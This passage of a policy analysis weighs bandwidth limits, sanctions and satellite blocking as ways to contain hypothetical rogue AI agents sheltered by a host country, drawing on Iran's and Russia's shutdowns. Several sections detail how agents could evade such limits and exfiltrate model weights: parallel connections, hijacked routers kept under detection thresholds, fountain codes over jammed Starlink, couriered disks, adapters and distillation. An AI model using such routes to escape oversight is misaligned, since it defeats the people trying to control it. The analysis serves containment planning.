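Iran's shutdowns offer a rough test of how well payments keep working when a country loses nearly all its foreign traffic. Most of the figures come from companies that sell blockchain analysis to banks, exchanges and governments, so those companies have an interest in finding activity worth investigating.

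In the second shutdown of 2026, payments fell much less than Iran's overall traffic, which dropped to well under 1% of its previous level (Cloudflare, 2026). TRM Labs' *How Iran’s Crypto Market is Reacting to Conflict* reports that cryptocurrency transaction volume fell about 80% between 27 February and 1 March. The analytics firm Crystal Intelligence estimated that Nobitex, the country's largest exchange, processed more than $100 million during the war, about 20% of its usual activity (Reuters investigation, carried in Al Arabiya's *IRGC used country’s largest cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex to move millions*, 2026). The Iran Blockchain Association, an Iranian trade body, said transaction volumes fell 70% over about 70 days, according to bne IntelliNews's *Iran's digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026).

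It is plausible that so many transactions got through because each one uses little data. If Nobitex's $100 million had moved in stablecoin transfers of $1,000 each, the 100,000 transfers would have come to about 35 megabytes. One link at 140 kilobits per second could carry that in 33 minutes.

TRM Labs attributes the fall largely to the internet restrictions, which cut off customers and automated trading systems, but it also lists several other causes. The exchanges Wallex and Ramzinex suspended cryptocurrency withdrawals, and Tabdeal processed them only twice a day. On the central bank's orders, several exchanges temporarily stopped trading USDT for tomans, the main way to change between cryptocurrency and Iranian money. Wallex also blamed an outage on a power failure at its data centre. The shutdown alone may therefore have stopped less than 80% of payments.

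EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) tracks Bitcoin transactions through both shutdowns. In the first week of the January shutdown, activity was nearly 90% below its baseline. In the second shutdown, it started at about 20% of the baseline and passed 75% by the end. The article cites no source for these data, though its starting figure for the second shutdown is close to the other estimates. If the recovery is real, one likely reason is that the authorities began selling unrestricted access to approved businesses in April. The deeper fall in January would also make sense, because the authorities had cut the domestic network too, so customers couldn't reach even an exchange in their own city.

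Blockchain records don't show who was paying. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the analytics firm Elliptic saw a very large outflow from the exchange Nobitex on 9 January, the day after the blackout began, and some outflows continued after that. Hardly any ordinary customers could have been online, so Nobitex may have been moving its own reserves, or people with exempt connections may have been withdrawing their money. The US Treasury later accused Nobitex of helping to shield the regime's wealth during the wartime blackouts. Nobitex denies any connection with the government.

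There is less evidence from June 2025, when hackers calling themselves Predatory Sparrow took more than $90 million in cryptocurrency from the exchange Nobitex and destroyed it by sending it to addresses that nobody can spend from. The Human Rights Foundation notes that this happened during a nationwide blackout. The hackers must have had either the exchange's keys or a working route into its systems. With the keys, they could have made the transfers from any country.

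All these measurements depend on knowing which addresses belong to Iranians, and analysts disagree widely on such questions. In a Reuters investigation, Finch, Martell and colleagues collected three estimates of the illicit money that has passed through Nobitex: $366 million from Elliptic, about $68 million from Chainalysis and $22 million from Crystal Intelligence. Crystal counted only direct transfers from sanctioned wallets, which explains some of the gap. Nobitex also changes its addresses regularly and has advised customers to use several, so analysts probably miss some of its activity.

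### What sanctions on the exchanges achieved

The American government then tried refusal on a large scale. On 2 June 2026, a week after the shutdown ended, the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance* announced sanctions on Nobitex and three other exchanges. The Treasury later added a fifth, Aban Tether. Its sanctions office, OFAC (2026), warns that foreign banks may lose their accounts at American banks if they knowingly handle significant transactions for these exchanges. Many banks need those accounts to make dollar payments, so the threat reaches companies outside the United States.

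Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had seized about a billion dollars of Iran's cryptocurrency, according to ABC News' *US sanctions Iran's largest digital asset exchange Nobitex and 3 others* (2026). That is about a tenth of the nearly $10 billion that TRM Labs estimates moved through Iran in 2025. But in September, three months after the sanctions, InternetUA's summary described Iranian companies using USDT and bitcoin to settle foreign trade through domestic exchanges. A businessman close to the government said cryptocurrency payment for exports had become fully established.

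Iran's central bank and exchanges could stop some transactions much faster than Washington could. In early December, eight Iranian platforms reportedly limited online withdrawals and Nobitex suspended USDT trading, according to EconoTimes' *Iranian Rial Reported at 3.04 Million per U.S. Dollar* (2026). A government that doesn't cooperate would have the same power over its exchanges, but might not use it against agents.

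### North Korea's thefts

North Korea has made far more money from cryptocurrency than its internet capacity would suggest. The country announces only 1,024 IPv4 addresses, and its known cable links run through China and Russia. Yet in February 2025 the FBI said North Korea had stolen about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose software Bybit used to approve large transfers. They altered the software's web page so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer while signing a transaction that handed over control of a wallet. Little of this needed much bandwidth, and the final transfers would have taken a few kilobytes at most.

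The FBI published a list of the thieves' blockchain addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block money coming from them. By then the thieves had spread some of it over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, had lost track of 28% and had frozen less than 4%.

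This doesn't prove that hackers can steal billions from behind a tiny national connection, because much of North Korea's work takes place elsewhere. A US Army manual from 2020 says that many members of the country's main hacking unit work from countries such as China, Russia, India, Malaysia and Belarus. The United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea reported a similar pattern among the country's computer workers, who take remote jobs under false names and send their wages home. One government told the panel in 2024 that about 3,000 of these workers were abroad and 1,000 were in North Korea. Neither source shows where the Bybit thieves were working.

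Rogue AI copies abroad could earn and spend money for copies inside the restricted country, much as North Korean workers abroad earn money for their government. Restrictions at the border wouldn't affect the payments these outside copies make. But police could seize the servers the copies abroad run on, whereas China and Russia have long tolerated North Korean workers.

### Where agents differ from these users

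Iranian traders and North Korean hackers are people, so they can show identity documents, meet a broker in person and collect cash. Most of them also have a state's permission or protection. An AI agent would have to forge documents or pay somebody to open an account for it. In 2025 Black and colleagues found that AI models struggled with identity checks when trying to obtain resources, but models have since become much more capable, so this finding is weak reassurance.

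Agents might also need banks less than people do. North Korea wants foreign currency and goods, so it eventually has to find a broker or exchange willing to take stolen coins. An agent that mainly wants computing power could pay a hosting company in cryptocurrency and never convert it to ordinary money. No case from Iran or North Korea tests this, and it wouldn't show up in Iran's national totals, because a few agents' payments for servers would be too small to notice among the transactions of millions of people.

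## Moving model files across a restricted border

A payment fits in a few hundred bytes, but the weights of a strong model take up hundreds of billions of bytes. A slow link that hardly affects payments or messages can therefore delay a model file by more than a year. This works only if the limit covers everything the agents can send, and the delay matters only if they don't already have a copy on the other side.

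### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes each, the usual full precision, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes. Unsloth's guide *Qwen3.8* lists 56 gigabytes for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Unsloth shrinks published models to run on cheaper hardware. The largest model in the family has 2.4 trillion parameters and takes up 4,900 gigabytes.

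Anyone can make such a file smaller by rounding each number to fewer bits, a technique called quantization. The French company Mistral has released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. According to Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, the file takes up 1,115 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, 605 at 4 bits, and 233 in the smallest version. In Unsloth's tests, the 4-bit version picked the same next token as the original 97.8% of the time, and the smallest version did so 90.6% of the time.

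The smallest version is probably worse than those percentages suggest. An agent writes thousands of tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. If the disagreements were independent, the 4-bit version would match the original for 32 tokens in a row about half the time, and the smallest version only about 4% of the time. A different token isn't always a worse one, but Unsloth itself says that single-token agreement is a poor guide to real use. When it shrank Qwen3.8-27B to 6.2 gigabytes, agreement fell to about 72%. A 9.8-gigabyte version still wrote a working web program with one small bug, though one program is limited evidence.

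Some developers publish their models already compressed, which leaves less room to shrink them further. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored mostly at 4 bits, and Hugging Face lists its files at 1,560 gigabytes. One volunteer's version in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026) averages fewer than 3 bits per parameter but is still about 60% of the published size.

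The sizes of the strongest closed models are mostly secret. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model are probably the best available guide to them.

### How long one transfer takes

The time a file needs follows from its size and the speed of the link:

time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ bits per second

At 140 kilobits per second, about Russia's limit for Twitter, a 700-gigabyte file would take 463 days to transfer. The table also includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer. A user on Hugging Face put its size at 865 gigabytes in 64 parts, which is roughly consistent with the 13.9-gigabyte parts in DeepSeek's own listing.

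| Model | Gigabytes | At 140 kilobits per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, smallest version | 6.2 | 4.1 days | 1.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| Qwen3.8-27B, full precision | 56 | 37 days | 12 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 4-bit | 112 | 74 days | 25 hours | 15 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, smallest version | 233 | 154 days | 2.2 days | 31 minutes |
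| Mistral Large 4, 4-bit | 605 | 400 days | 5.6 days | 1.3 hours |
| *A 700-gigabyte file* | 700 | 463 days | 6.5 days | 1.6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as published | 865 | 1.6 years | 8 days | 1.9 hours |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,560 | 2.8 years | 14 days | 3.5 hours |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T, full precision | 4,900 | 8.9 years | 45 days | 11 hours |

Real transfers take a few percent longer because every packet also carries addresses and other overhead. For Qwen3.8-27B at full precision and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Unsloth gives the memory needed to run each model, so the files may be slightly smaller.

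No connection stays up for 463 days, but an interruption loses little progress. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3 in 96 parts, most of them about 17 gigabytes, and ordinary download programs can resume a part where it stopped.

The middle speed column matters most for choosing a limit. A 10-megabit-per-second connection feels slow to a household but delivers most of these models within two weeks. A limit would have to keep the agents' combined speed below about 178 kilobits per second to make a 700-gigabyte transfer take at least a year.

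### Many connections at once

Russia's limit on Twitter applied to each connection, and a file is easy to divide. With a per-connection limit, the time becomes

time in seconds = 8 × bytes ÷ (number of connections × bits per second for each)

until the line itself is full. A hundred connections at 140 kilobits per second carry 14 megabits per second together, so the 700-gigabyte file crosses in 4.6 days instead of 463. A thousand connections need 11 hours. The agents wouldn't even have to cut up the file themselves. If they fetched each part of Kimi K3 over its own connection, all 96 at the same time, the model would arrive in about 11 days rather than 2.8 years.

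A hundred long-lived connections between the same two machines would look odd to anyone monitoring the traffic. But ten servers inside the country and ten outside make a hundred pairs, and each pair needs only one connection.

A cap on how much data each connection can carry, like Russia's 16-kilobyte limit, is harder to get around. Sending 700 gigabytes in 16-kilobyte pieces takes about 43 million connections. A machine would finish in five days if it opened 100 connections a second, or in seven weeks at ten a second. Sending a file out of the country might take about half as many connections, because uploads on the Russian mobile network stalled only after 32,000 bytes or more.

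If one machine opened 8.6 million connections in a day, equipment that counts connections for each address would find it within minutes and could block it. If the agents split the work across a thousand machines, each would open about 8,600 connections a day, which might pass for the traffic of a busy office. The agents would need control of those machines and a program abroad to put the pieces back in order. Agents that can already break into servers could do both, but using so many machines would give investigators many more chances to notice something.

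A daily allowance for each user has the same weakness. At 1 gigabyte a day, sending 700 gigabytes takes almost two years over one line but only a day over 700 lines. If the agents had hijacked 10,000 home routers, each would have to send 70 megabytes, well within what a normal household uploads when backing up photos.

### A limit on the whole border

Only a limit on the total closes these gaps. How long the file then takes depends on the agents' share of the capacity.

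| Capacity left for the whole country | 700 gigabytes if agents get all of it | If agents get 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.6 hours | 6.5 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 6.5 days | 1.8 years |

A cautious planner has to use the middle column, because an unwilling government can give the agents' data centre priority. On that assumption, guaranteeing even 30 days would mean limiting the whole country to a shared 2.2 megabits per second, less than one high-definition video normally needs.

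The limit in the right-hand column would do less harm, but still too much. In a country of 10 million people, 1 gigabit per second gives each person 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, each second. That would disrupt hospitals and banks immediately, and the agents would still have their file in a week.

AI developers similarly limit how much data can leave their data centres, so that a thief, or a model trying to escape, would need a long time to get the weights out. This works much better for one building than for a country, because the building's owner controls every cable and machine, knows what normal traffic looks like and can switch off the line without asking anyone. Most of what the building sends is text, which needs little capacity, so a tight limit doesn't interfere with normal use. A country has thousands of separate lines and many companies with legitimate reasons to send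 large files, and in this case its government doesn't want the limit to work.

### Before or after the model arrives

If rogue agents are already running their own model on servers in the country, its weights have already crossed the border or never had to. Throttling international traffic can't undo that, and the agents can still copy the file between servers inside the country at full speed. At 1 gigabit per second, copying a 700-gigabyte model takes about 1.6 hours. If every server with a copy keeps sending it to another server at that speed, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or about 16 hours. The agents would run out of suitable processors long before they ran out of bandwidth.

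Many models are probably already in the country. Unsloth counted more than 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 versions in five days, and it is very unlikely that none reached a country with data centres. Downloadable models are only about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

That leaves a few situations in which a slow border still helps. Agents inside may want to bring in a newer model from abroad, or send out one they have trained or improved. Investigators may also have deleted every copy abroad, leaving the only one inside the country. In that last case, a total limit of 140 kilobits per second would delay a 700-gigabyte copy from getting back out by cable for 463 days. The delay would be useless if investigators had missed even one copy on a foreign server.

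Keeping newer models out is valuable because models improve so quickly. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks downloadable models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If that continued, it would grow about fifteenfold in 463 days, and a model that took that long to arrive would be far weaker than the ones defenders abroad were using by then. But it would be no less dangerous to anyone whose defences hadn't improved since it was sent.

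All of this favours acting early. An unrestricted 1-gigabit line can deliver the file before officials could call a meeting, so a limit that starts after the first alarm will often come too late. But a standing limit on a country where nobody has found rogue agents would be very hard to justify.

### Smaller files that do the same work

A limit that delays today's models long enough may not delay next year's long enough, because a better model can be smaller. In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, and announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro because the new model did better in tests by several parties. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash would be 552 gigabytes and would take a year to cross the border at 140 kilobits per second, seven months less than V4-Pro.

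Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters, is a stronger example. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* says that it outperforms Claude Opus 4.6, which usually succeeded in Palisade Research's replication tests. Its smallest version is 75 gigabytes, which would take about 50 days to transfer at 140 kilobits per second. That version agrees with the original on only 80% of tokens, so it may not outperform Opus 4.6. The strongest models have been getting bigger, as Kimi K3 shows, but the file needed for any given level of ability seems to be shrinking. A smaller file also runs on cheaper machines.

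Agents can often avoid sending a whole model. If the rogue AI is a modified version of a public model, they can send only the changes to someone who has the original. These changes are commonly stored as an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model's behaviour. A 200-megabyte adapter would cross in 3.2 hours, and some useful updates are far smaller.

People could also send a model's answers as text instead of sending the model itself. In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes and would cross in 2.6 days. A limit on large files wouldn't stop this, but the receiving side would need enough processors to train on the text, and the result wouldn't be the same model.

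### A disk in a suitcase

A file doesn't have to travel by cable at all. A portable disk that holds 4 terabytes fits in a pocket. If somebody carries a full one across the border in 24 hours, the data rate is

8 × 4,000,000,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 370 megabits per second

which is more than 2,600 times the speed of a link at 140 kilobits per second. With only the 700-gigabyte file on the disk, the trip still works out at 65 megabits per second. Loading and unloading at 500 megabytes per second adds 23 minutes at each end. Even a parcel that takes a week averages over 9 megabits per second.

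Agents can't carry a disk, so they need a person to move it. They could mail it or hire a courier who doesn't know what is on it. Border guards would struggle to find it, because an encrypted model looks like any other encrypted data, and a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 700 gigabytes. Foreign governments could search every traveller entering or leaving and still miss most model files. If the host government wants the file to cross, it can put the disk in a diplomatic bag.

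A disk for large files and a throttled link for short messages give agents nearly everything an open connection would, as long as they can wait a day or so for the files.

This route is limited by how often agents have to use it and whether they can find help. Each trip involves someone who might talk or get caught, and a courier has to deliver the disk to a particular place. That place could give investigators a better lead than anything in the traffic records.

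### Satellite terminals

Satellite terminals also avoid a country's cables and gateways, and Iran in 2026 is the best test of how well a government can stop them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Ahmad Ahmadian, who heads a group that helps Iranians get around censorship, estimated in January that the country had about 50,000 Starlink terminals. People bought them abroad, smuggled them in and traded them on the black market, and activists said that SpaceX appeared to have waived its fees. Disks are many times smaller than terminals, so they are probably even harder to stop at the border.

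Euronews reported that owning a terminal in Iran could mean six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten could mean up to ten years. Yet Iran told a panel of the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union that it was struggling to find and disable the terminals by itself, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026).

Iran also jammed Starlink's signals, but the evidence for how well this worked is thin. CircleID quotes Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, an Iranian human-rights organisation, as saying that the share of disrupted Starlink traffic rose from about 30% to more than 80% within a day. Filterwatch put packet loss at up to 40% in parts of Tehran. The two figures aren't independent, since Aceto and colleagues describe Filterwatch as a Miaan project. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces the 80% figure to anonymous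 reports from users. According to Aceto and colleagues, the worst losses affected only some areas for some of the time, and connections elsewhere were disrupted less or not at all.

The only direct measurements come from a single Starlink terminal. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026), the terminal detected false GPS signals, which can make it miscalculate its position, and lost a steady 20% of its packets. The connection never stabilized during the 24-minute recording.

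These reports give packet loss rather than speeds, so the time needed to send a model file has to be estimated. Without jamming, a terminal that uploads at 20 megabits per second would send 700 gigabytes in 3.2 days, and ten such terminals would take 8 hours. With 20% packet loss and a round trip of 50 milliseconds, the formula for ordinary TCP connections gives about 0.64 megabits per second, at which the file would take 102 days. The real speed would probably be even lower, because the formula is unreliable at such high loss.

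But agents don't have to use TCP. They can send the file with a fountain code, which mixes pieces of the file into an endless series of packets. The receiver can rebuild the file from almost any set of packets whose total size is slightly more than the file's, so the sender doesn't have to resend lost packets. Losing 20% of packets then reduces the speed by little more than 20%, and the file takes about four days. At 80% loss it takes 16 days. Jamming that ruins a video call would therefore only slow the transfer of a model file, unless it broke the link for long periods.

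In Iran, the government wanted the terminals off, but the company abroad kept them running. Iran had asked the same panel to make the United States and Norway, where Starlink holds its international registration, block the service. If those two governments wanted to contain a rogue AI, they could order SpaceX to block it, and the company could refuse every terminal in the affected country without any jamming. A terminal might still connect if it were close to the border, disguised its position, or used the satellites of another country that hadn't joined the effort.

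## What each measure costs the country's people

The main argument for partial measures is that they should do less harm than complete disconnection to people who have nothing to do with rogue AI. Evidence from Iran and Russia mostly supports this for any single day, but the comparison is less clear over a year or more because governments tend to keep milder restrictions in place longer.

### The cost of Iran's shutdowns

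Most of the estimates below appear in ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). The engineers' figure is from Şanlı's *Iran's internet shutdown costing economy over $20 million daily* (2026), and Top10VPN's is from Fox News.

| Who made the estimate | Loss per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Computer Engineers Organization, January | More than $20 million | Direct losses, mainly in digital and IT businesses |
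| Communications ministry, January | $32 million to $38 million, depending on the exchange rate | The digital economy and side effects, by an unexplained calculation |
| Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, January | $37.4 million | COST, a calculator that estimates lost productivity, online sales and remote work from national statistics |
| Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, April | $30 million to $40 million direct, $70 million to $80 million in all | Estimates he didn't name |
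| Factnameh, a Persian fact-checking site, April | $40 million | The digital economy's share of national output |

Factnameh used the simplest method, multiplying Iran's average daily output, $1,016 million, by the digital economy's share of about 4%. This assumes that the shutdown stopped the whole digital economy and cost other businesses nothing. The estimate is too high in counting all digital activity as lost, because domestic online services kept running during the second shutdown, and too low in leaving out other businesses' losses.

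Several estimates fall between $30 million and $40 million, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the ministry, Top10VPN and Factnameh were all trying to value the same digital economy. Accounts of the ministry's figure also conflict. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* gives $35 million a day as the loss to the core of the digital economy alone, whereas in January the minister had put the core at a tenth of the total.

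Even one official's figures vary between reports. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026) reports that Abbas Ashtiani, of an Iranian computer trade body, put the loss at $30 million to $35 million a day. Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock* reports that he put it at $10 million to $15 million. Both articles give a total of about $1 billion after some 50 days, or roughly $20 million a day, which is outside both ranges.

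The war makes all of this harder to measure. The Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator Methodology* (2025) points out that shutdowns don't happen at random. Governments impose them during crises that damage the economy anyway, so simply comparing the economy before and after a shutdown overstates the harm the shutdown caused.

At $40 million a day, 88 days cost $3.5 billion, just under 1% of Iran's annual output. The loss fell very unevenly. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*, Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses could lose their livelihoods, and that only about 3% of digital workers had insurance. SBS reported that during the January blackout the government had said many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks offline, and the second shutdown lasted four times that long.

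### What Iranians said about it

On 27 May, a day after the reopening began, a deputy to Iran's president published the results of a national survey. A source told Filterwatch that the Iranian pollster ISPA had conducted it.

| Effect of the restrictions | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to business or income | 47.5% |
| Disrupted education | 36.1% |
| Less access to news and information | 31.9% |
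| Trouble keeping in touch with family and friends | 30.7% |
| No noticeable effect | About 16% |

Only 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. The deputy was defending the decision to reopen, so he had a reason to publish supportive results. But a slanted question alone is unlikely to explain such a large margin.

In the survey, 37.7% wanted unrestricted internet, while 51.2% wanted a return to conditions before 8 January, when Iran was already blocking many foreign sites. Some of those who chose the earlier, filtered internet may have done so because it seemed the most they could get. The survey also found that 78% considered access to the internet unfair, probably in large part because of the exemptions for officials and paying businesses, which wouldn't exist if everyone were equally cut off.

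### Russia's mobile restrictions

Russia's restrictions mostly affect mobile phones and leave home connections working, but they still interrupt a lot of daily life. Card payments fail and taxi apps stop working, according to Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026). In a March 2026 poll by the Levada Center, 77% of Russians said they had had trouble with mobile internet in the past month. Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reports that state-owned firms have gone back to landline phones, and The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes people returning to cash and paper maps.

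Amnezia, a VPN provider that benefits from concern about restrictions, recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Pedler (2026) reports in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* that they lasted from a few hours to three days, and that speeds sometimes fell until only basic text pages were usable. Na Svyazi, which relies largely on users' reports, counts about 2,000 shutdowns a month. The two must define a disruption very differently, so neither count is a good measure of harm.

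An allowlist can also make people dependent on a few companies. A Russian who travels for work told Pedler that after an attack on Yandex's data centres he couldn't order groceries, call a taxi or use navigation, because the list had no alternatives to Yandex's services.

Some of the harm is to people's safety, which estimates of lost output leave out. In Russia, officials say the restrictions stop Ukrainian drones from navigating by mobile networks. But *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that warnings sometimes arrive after the strike or not at all, because many people get them through apps and Telegram.

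Lost traffic is also a poor measure of harm. Mobile traffic in the second quarter of 2026 was 6% lower than a year earlier, Antipov reported in October, and the industry thinks it would have grown by 15 to 17% without the restrictions. On that estimate, Russians used almost a fifth less mobile data than they would have without them. Fixed-line traffic grew by 55% over the same period, an increase about seven times as large in gigabytes as the mobile shortfall. Total traffic therefore rose while people were struggling to pay in shops, and a faster home connection doesn't help a driver find an address.

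Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts Russia's losses that year at $11.9 billion, the highest of any country. This is about 0.5% of Russia's annual output, half the share that Iran lost in 88 days, as Russia's economy is almost seven times the size of Iran's. The cap that stalled connections after 16 kilobytes accounts for $3.73 billion of the $11.9 billion, which Top10VPN calls a high-level approximation.

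Narrow measures can cost far less. In 2025, Jordan restricted messaging apps to prevent cheating in exams, but for no more than 90 minutes at a time and only at a few mobile masts near exam centres. The cost was too small for Top10VPN to include. A limit on one data centre would be similarly narrow, if outsiders could enforce it.

### Slow and tiered service in Iran

Iran has imposed partial restrictions both before and after its complete shutdowns. In autumn 2022 the authorities cut mobile networks at night but left fixed lines on. Online payments reportedly halved in the first two weeks of the protests, according to *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*. ASL19 reports that an official of Tehran's Chamber of Commerce claimed business losses of about $2.4 billion. The nightly cuts alone are unlikely to have cost that much, since the losses, spread over two weeks, would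 be more than four times Factnameh's daily figure for a complete shutdown. The total probably includes the effects of the protests and of newly blocked platforms.

After the reopening in May 2026, people were online again but paid more for a worse service. In *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026), users said that speeds had fallen further by late June and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. In August, one user said Internet Pro, the service for approved users, cost ten times the ordinary price, and others complained that their mobile data ran out unusually fast (Gooya News). In October, the two largest mobile operators raised their prices by up to 40%, according to Radio Farda, though high inflation explains at least part of the increase.

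Exempting businesses doesn't protect them either. During the shutdown, Mehdi Omidvar, a spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber, argued that a seller with access gains nothing if customers have none. An allowlist that admits only companies leaves this problem in place, while slowing service for everyone avoids it as long as customers can still load a shop's page.

### A milder measure kept for longer

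Suppose that complete disconnection costs a country like Iran $40 million a day, that a milder measure costs a fixed fraction of that, and that neither figure changes over time. Then

days until the milder measure has cost as much = days of complete disconnection ÷ fraction

Two estimates give a rough guide to the fraction. Trbovic's *Iran is Losing More than USD $1M GDP Daily from Blocking Internet* puts the loss from mobile outages and blocked services at $720 million over 600 days, or $1.2 million a day. If Top10VPN's figure for the Russian cap covers every day from 9 June to the end of 2025, the cap cost about 0.26% of Russia's daily output. The same calculator gives 3.7% for Iran's January blackout, about 14 times as much.

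| Daily cost of the milder measure | Source of the fraction | Time to match 88 days of complete disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 3% ($1.2 million) | Trbovic | 8 years |
| 7% ($2.8 million) | Top10VPN's figure for the Russian cap | 3.4 years |
| 25% ($10 million) | A guess for very slow service nationwide | Just under a year |
| 100% ($40 million) | A limit of 2.2 megabits per second for the whole country | 88 days |

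That last limit, which is needed to delay the transfer of a large model file for 30 days, would leave ordinary people with practically no internet access. Every measure that would spare them much of the harm of a full shutdown would also hinder agents less.

Trbovic's figure may be too low. The Internet Society, which published the figure, announced in June 2026 that it would remove most links to its cost calculator because such estimates need to be "as accurate as possible" (Internet Society's *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026)).

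The assumption of constant daily losses is also doubtful. Complete disconnection probably costs more each week as businesses use up their savings and close. A mild measure may cost less over time as people find substitutes, which is why Top10VPN stops counting a blocked social network after a year. Both effects favour the milder measure, although a company that needs fast foreign links may move abroad instead of adapting, and the country then loses its output for good.

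A mild measure would usually do less total harm than a full cutoff unless it lasted for years, which it might well do. Russia has slowed YouTube for more than two years, and a measure against rogue AI would have to continue until the host government acted or the agents were gone.

### Pressure on a company and on a government

Twitter removed 91% of the disputed posts while Russia was slowing its service in 2021, which suggests that throttling can win concessions from a company. But Twitter may have been responding to the threat of a complete block, and the much longer slowdown of YouTube hasn't led to a similar settlement.

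A government would feel the pressure differently, because most of the loss falls on other people. Iran's government accepted losses of tens of millions of dollars a day for 88 days to keep its population offline. It would be very unlikely to give in to a foreign slowdown that cost a tenth as much if it valued the agents or resented the demand.

Public anger might not change a government's mind either. Approval of Russia's president was 86% in May 2025, as the mobile shutdowns began to spread, and 85% in December, according to the Levada polls that Russian Election Monitor cites. The share of Russians who thought the country was going in the right direction fell from 73% in May 2025 to 55% in April 2026, but prices, taxes and the war may explain much of that. Russia's own government also imposed these restrictions, and if foreigners imposed them instead, it could direct the anger abroad.

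Business complaints have had more effect. They led Iran's authorities to approve Internet Pro, which helped the companies that had complained but left everyone else offline. A government under foreign pressure could likewise reserve whatever capacity remained for the people with the most influence over its decisions, who would then suffer least.

Graded pressure is still more likely to work when the government would lose little by complying. A government that merely doubts the foreign evidence, for example, might let inspectors into one data centre in return for faster links.

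### Easing a restriction

Carriers can restore a link's speed quickly and in steps, but the political process may take longer. In Iran, a government committee voted 9 to 2 on 25 May to restore access, and the next day an administrative court ordered the suspension of the resolution that had created the committee. The reopening went ahead anyway, but in September lawmakers received a new bill to tighten restrictions, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. Internet Pro also continued after the shutdown it was meant for, even though the head of the state inspection body asked the judiciary in June to stop it because of operators' violations, as the technology site Digiato reported.

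Both kinds of measure do some permanent harm. Businesses that have closed don't reopen when normal service returns, and skilled workers who have emigrated may not come back.

Easing the limits gradually also conflicts with containment. To reward a government for a first concession, other states would have to restore some capacity. Even a single fast line would let agents send a large model file abroad within hours, and tightening the limit again wouldn't bring the file back. Restoring access to read-only medical or news sites would be a safer reward.

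### Whether to admit to a slowdown

A slowdown is easier to deny than a complete disconnection. People in Moscow and St Petersburg lost mobile and home service on the morning of 23 November 2026, and nobody had established the cause by early afternoon, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). Anderson needed years of speed tests to make the case that Iran's early slowdowns were deliberate.

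Deniability could lower the risk of escalation. A government that hasn't been publicly humiliated is under less pressure to retaliate and can give way without appearing to have lost.

A government can't respond to a demand it doesn't know about. Russia's regulator announced that it was slowing Twitter and why. Without such an announcement, the target might blame a damaged cable or retaliate against the wrong country. Hospitals and companies would waste time looking for faults in their own equipment and wouldn't know whom to ask for an exemption. Secrecy may also prolong the harm. Top10VPN argues that the 16-kilobyte cap did Russia's government less political damage than an open ban because it was less visible, and a government has little reason to end a restriction that does it little damage.

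Other states could tell the target government only in private, which would make the demand clear and still leave room to back down quietly. This would be hard to keep secret, though, because every carrier serving the country would need instructions, and a carrier that refused could tell the customers it hoped to win.
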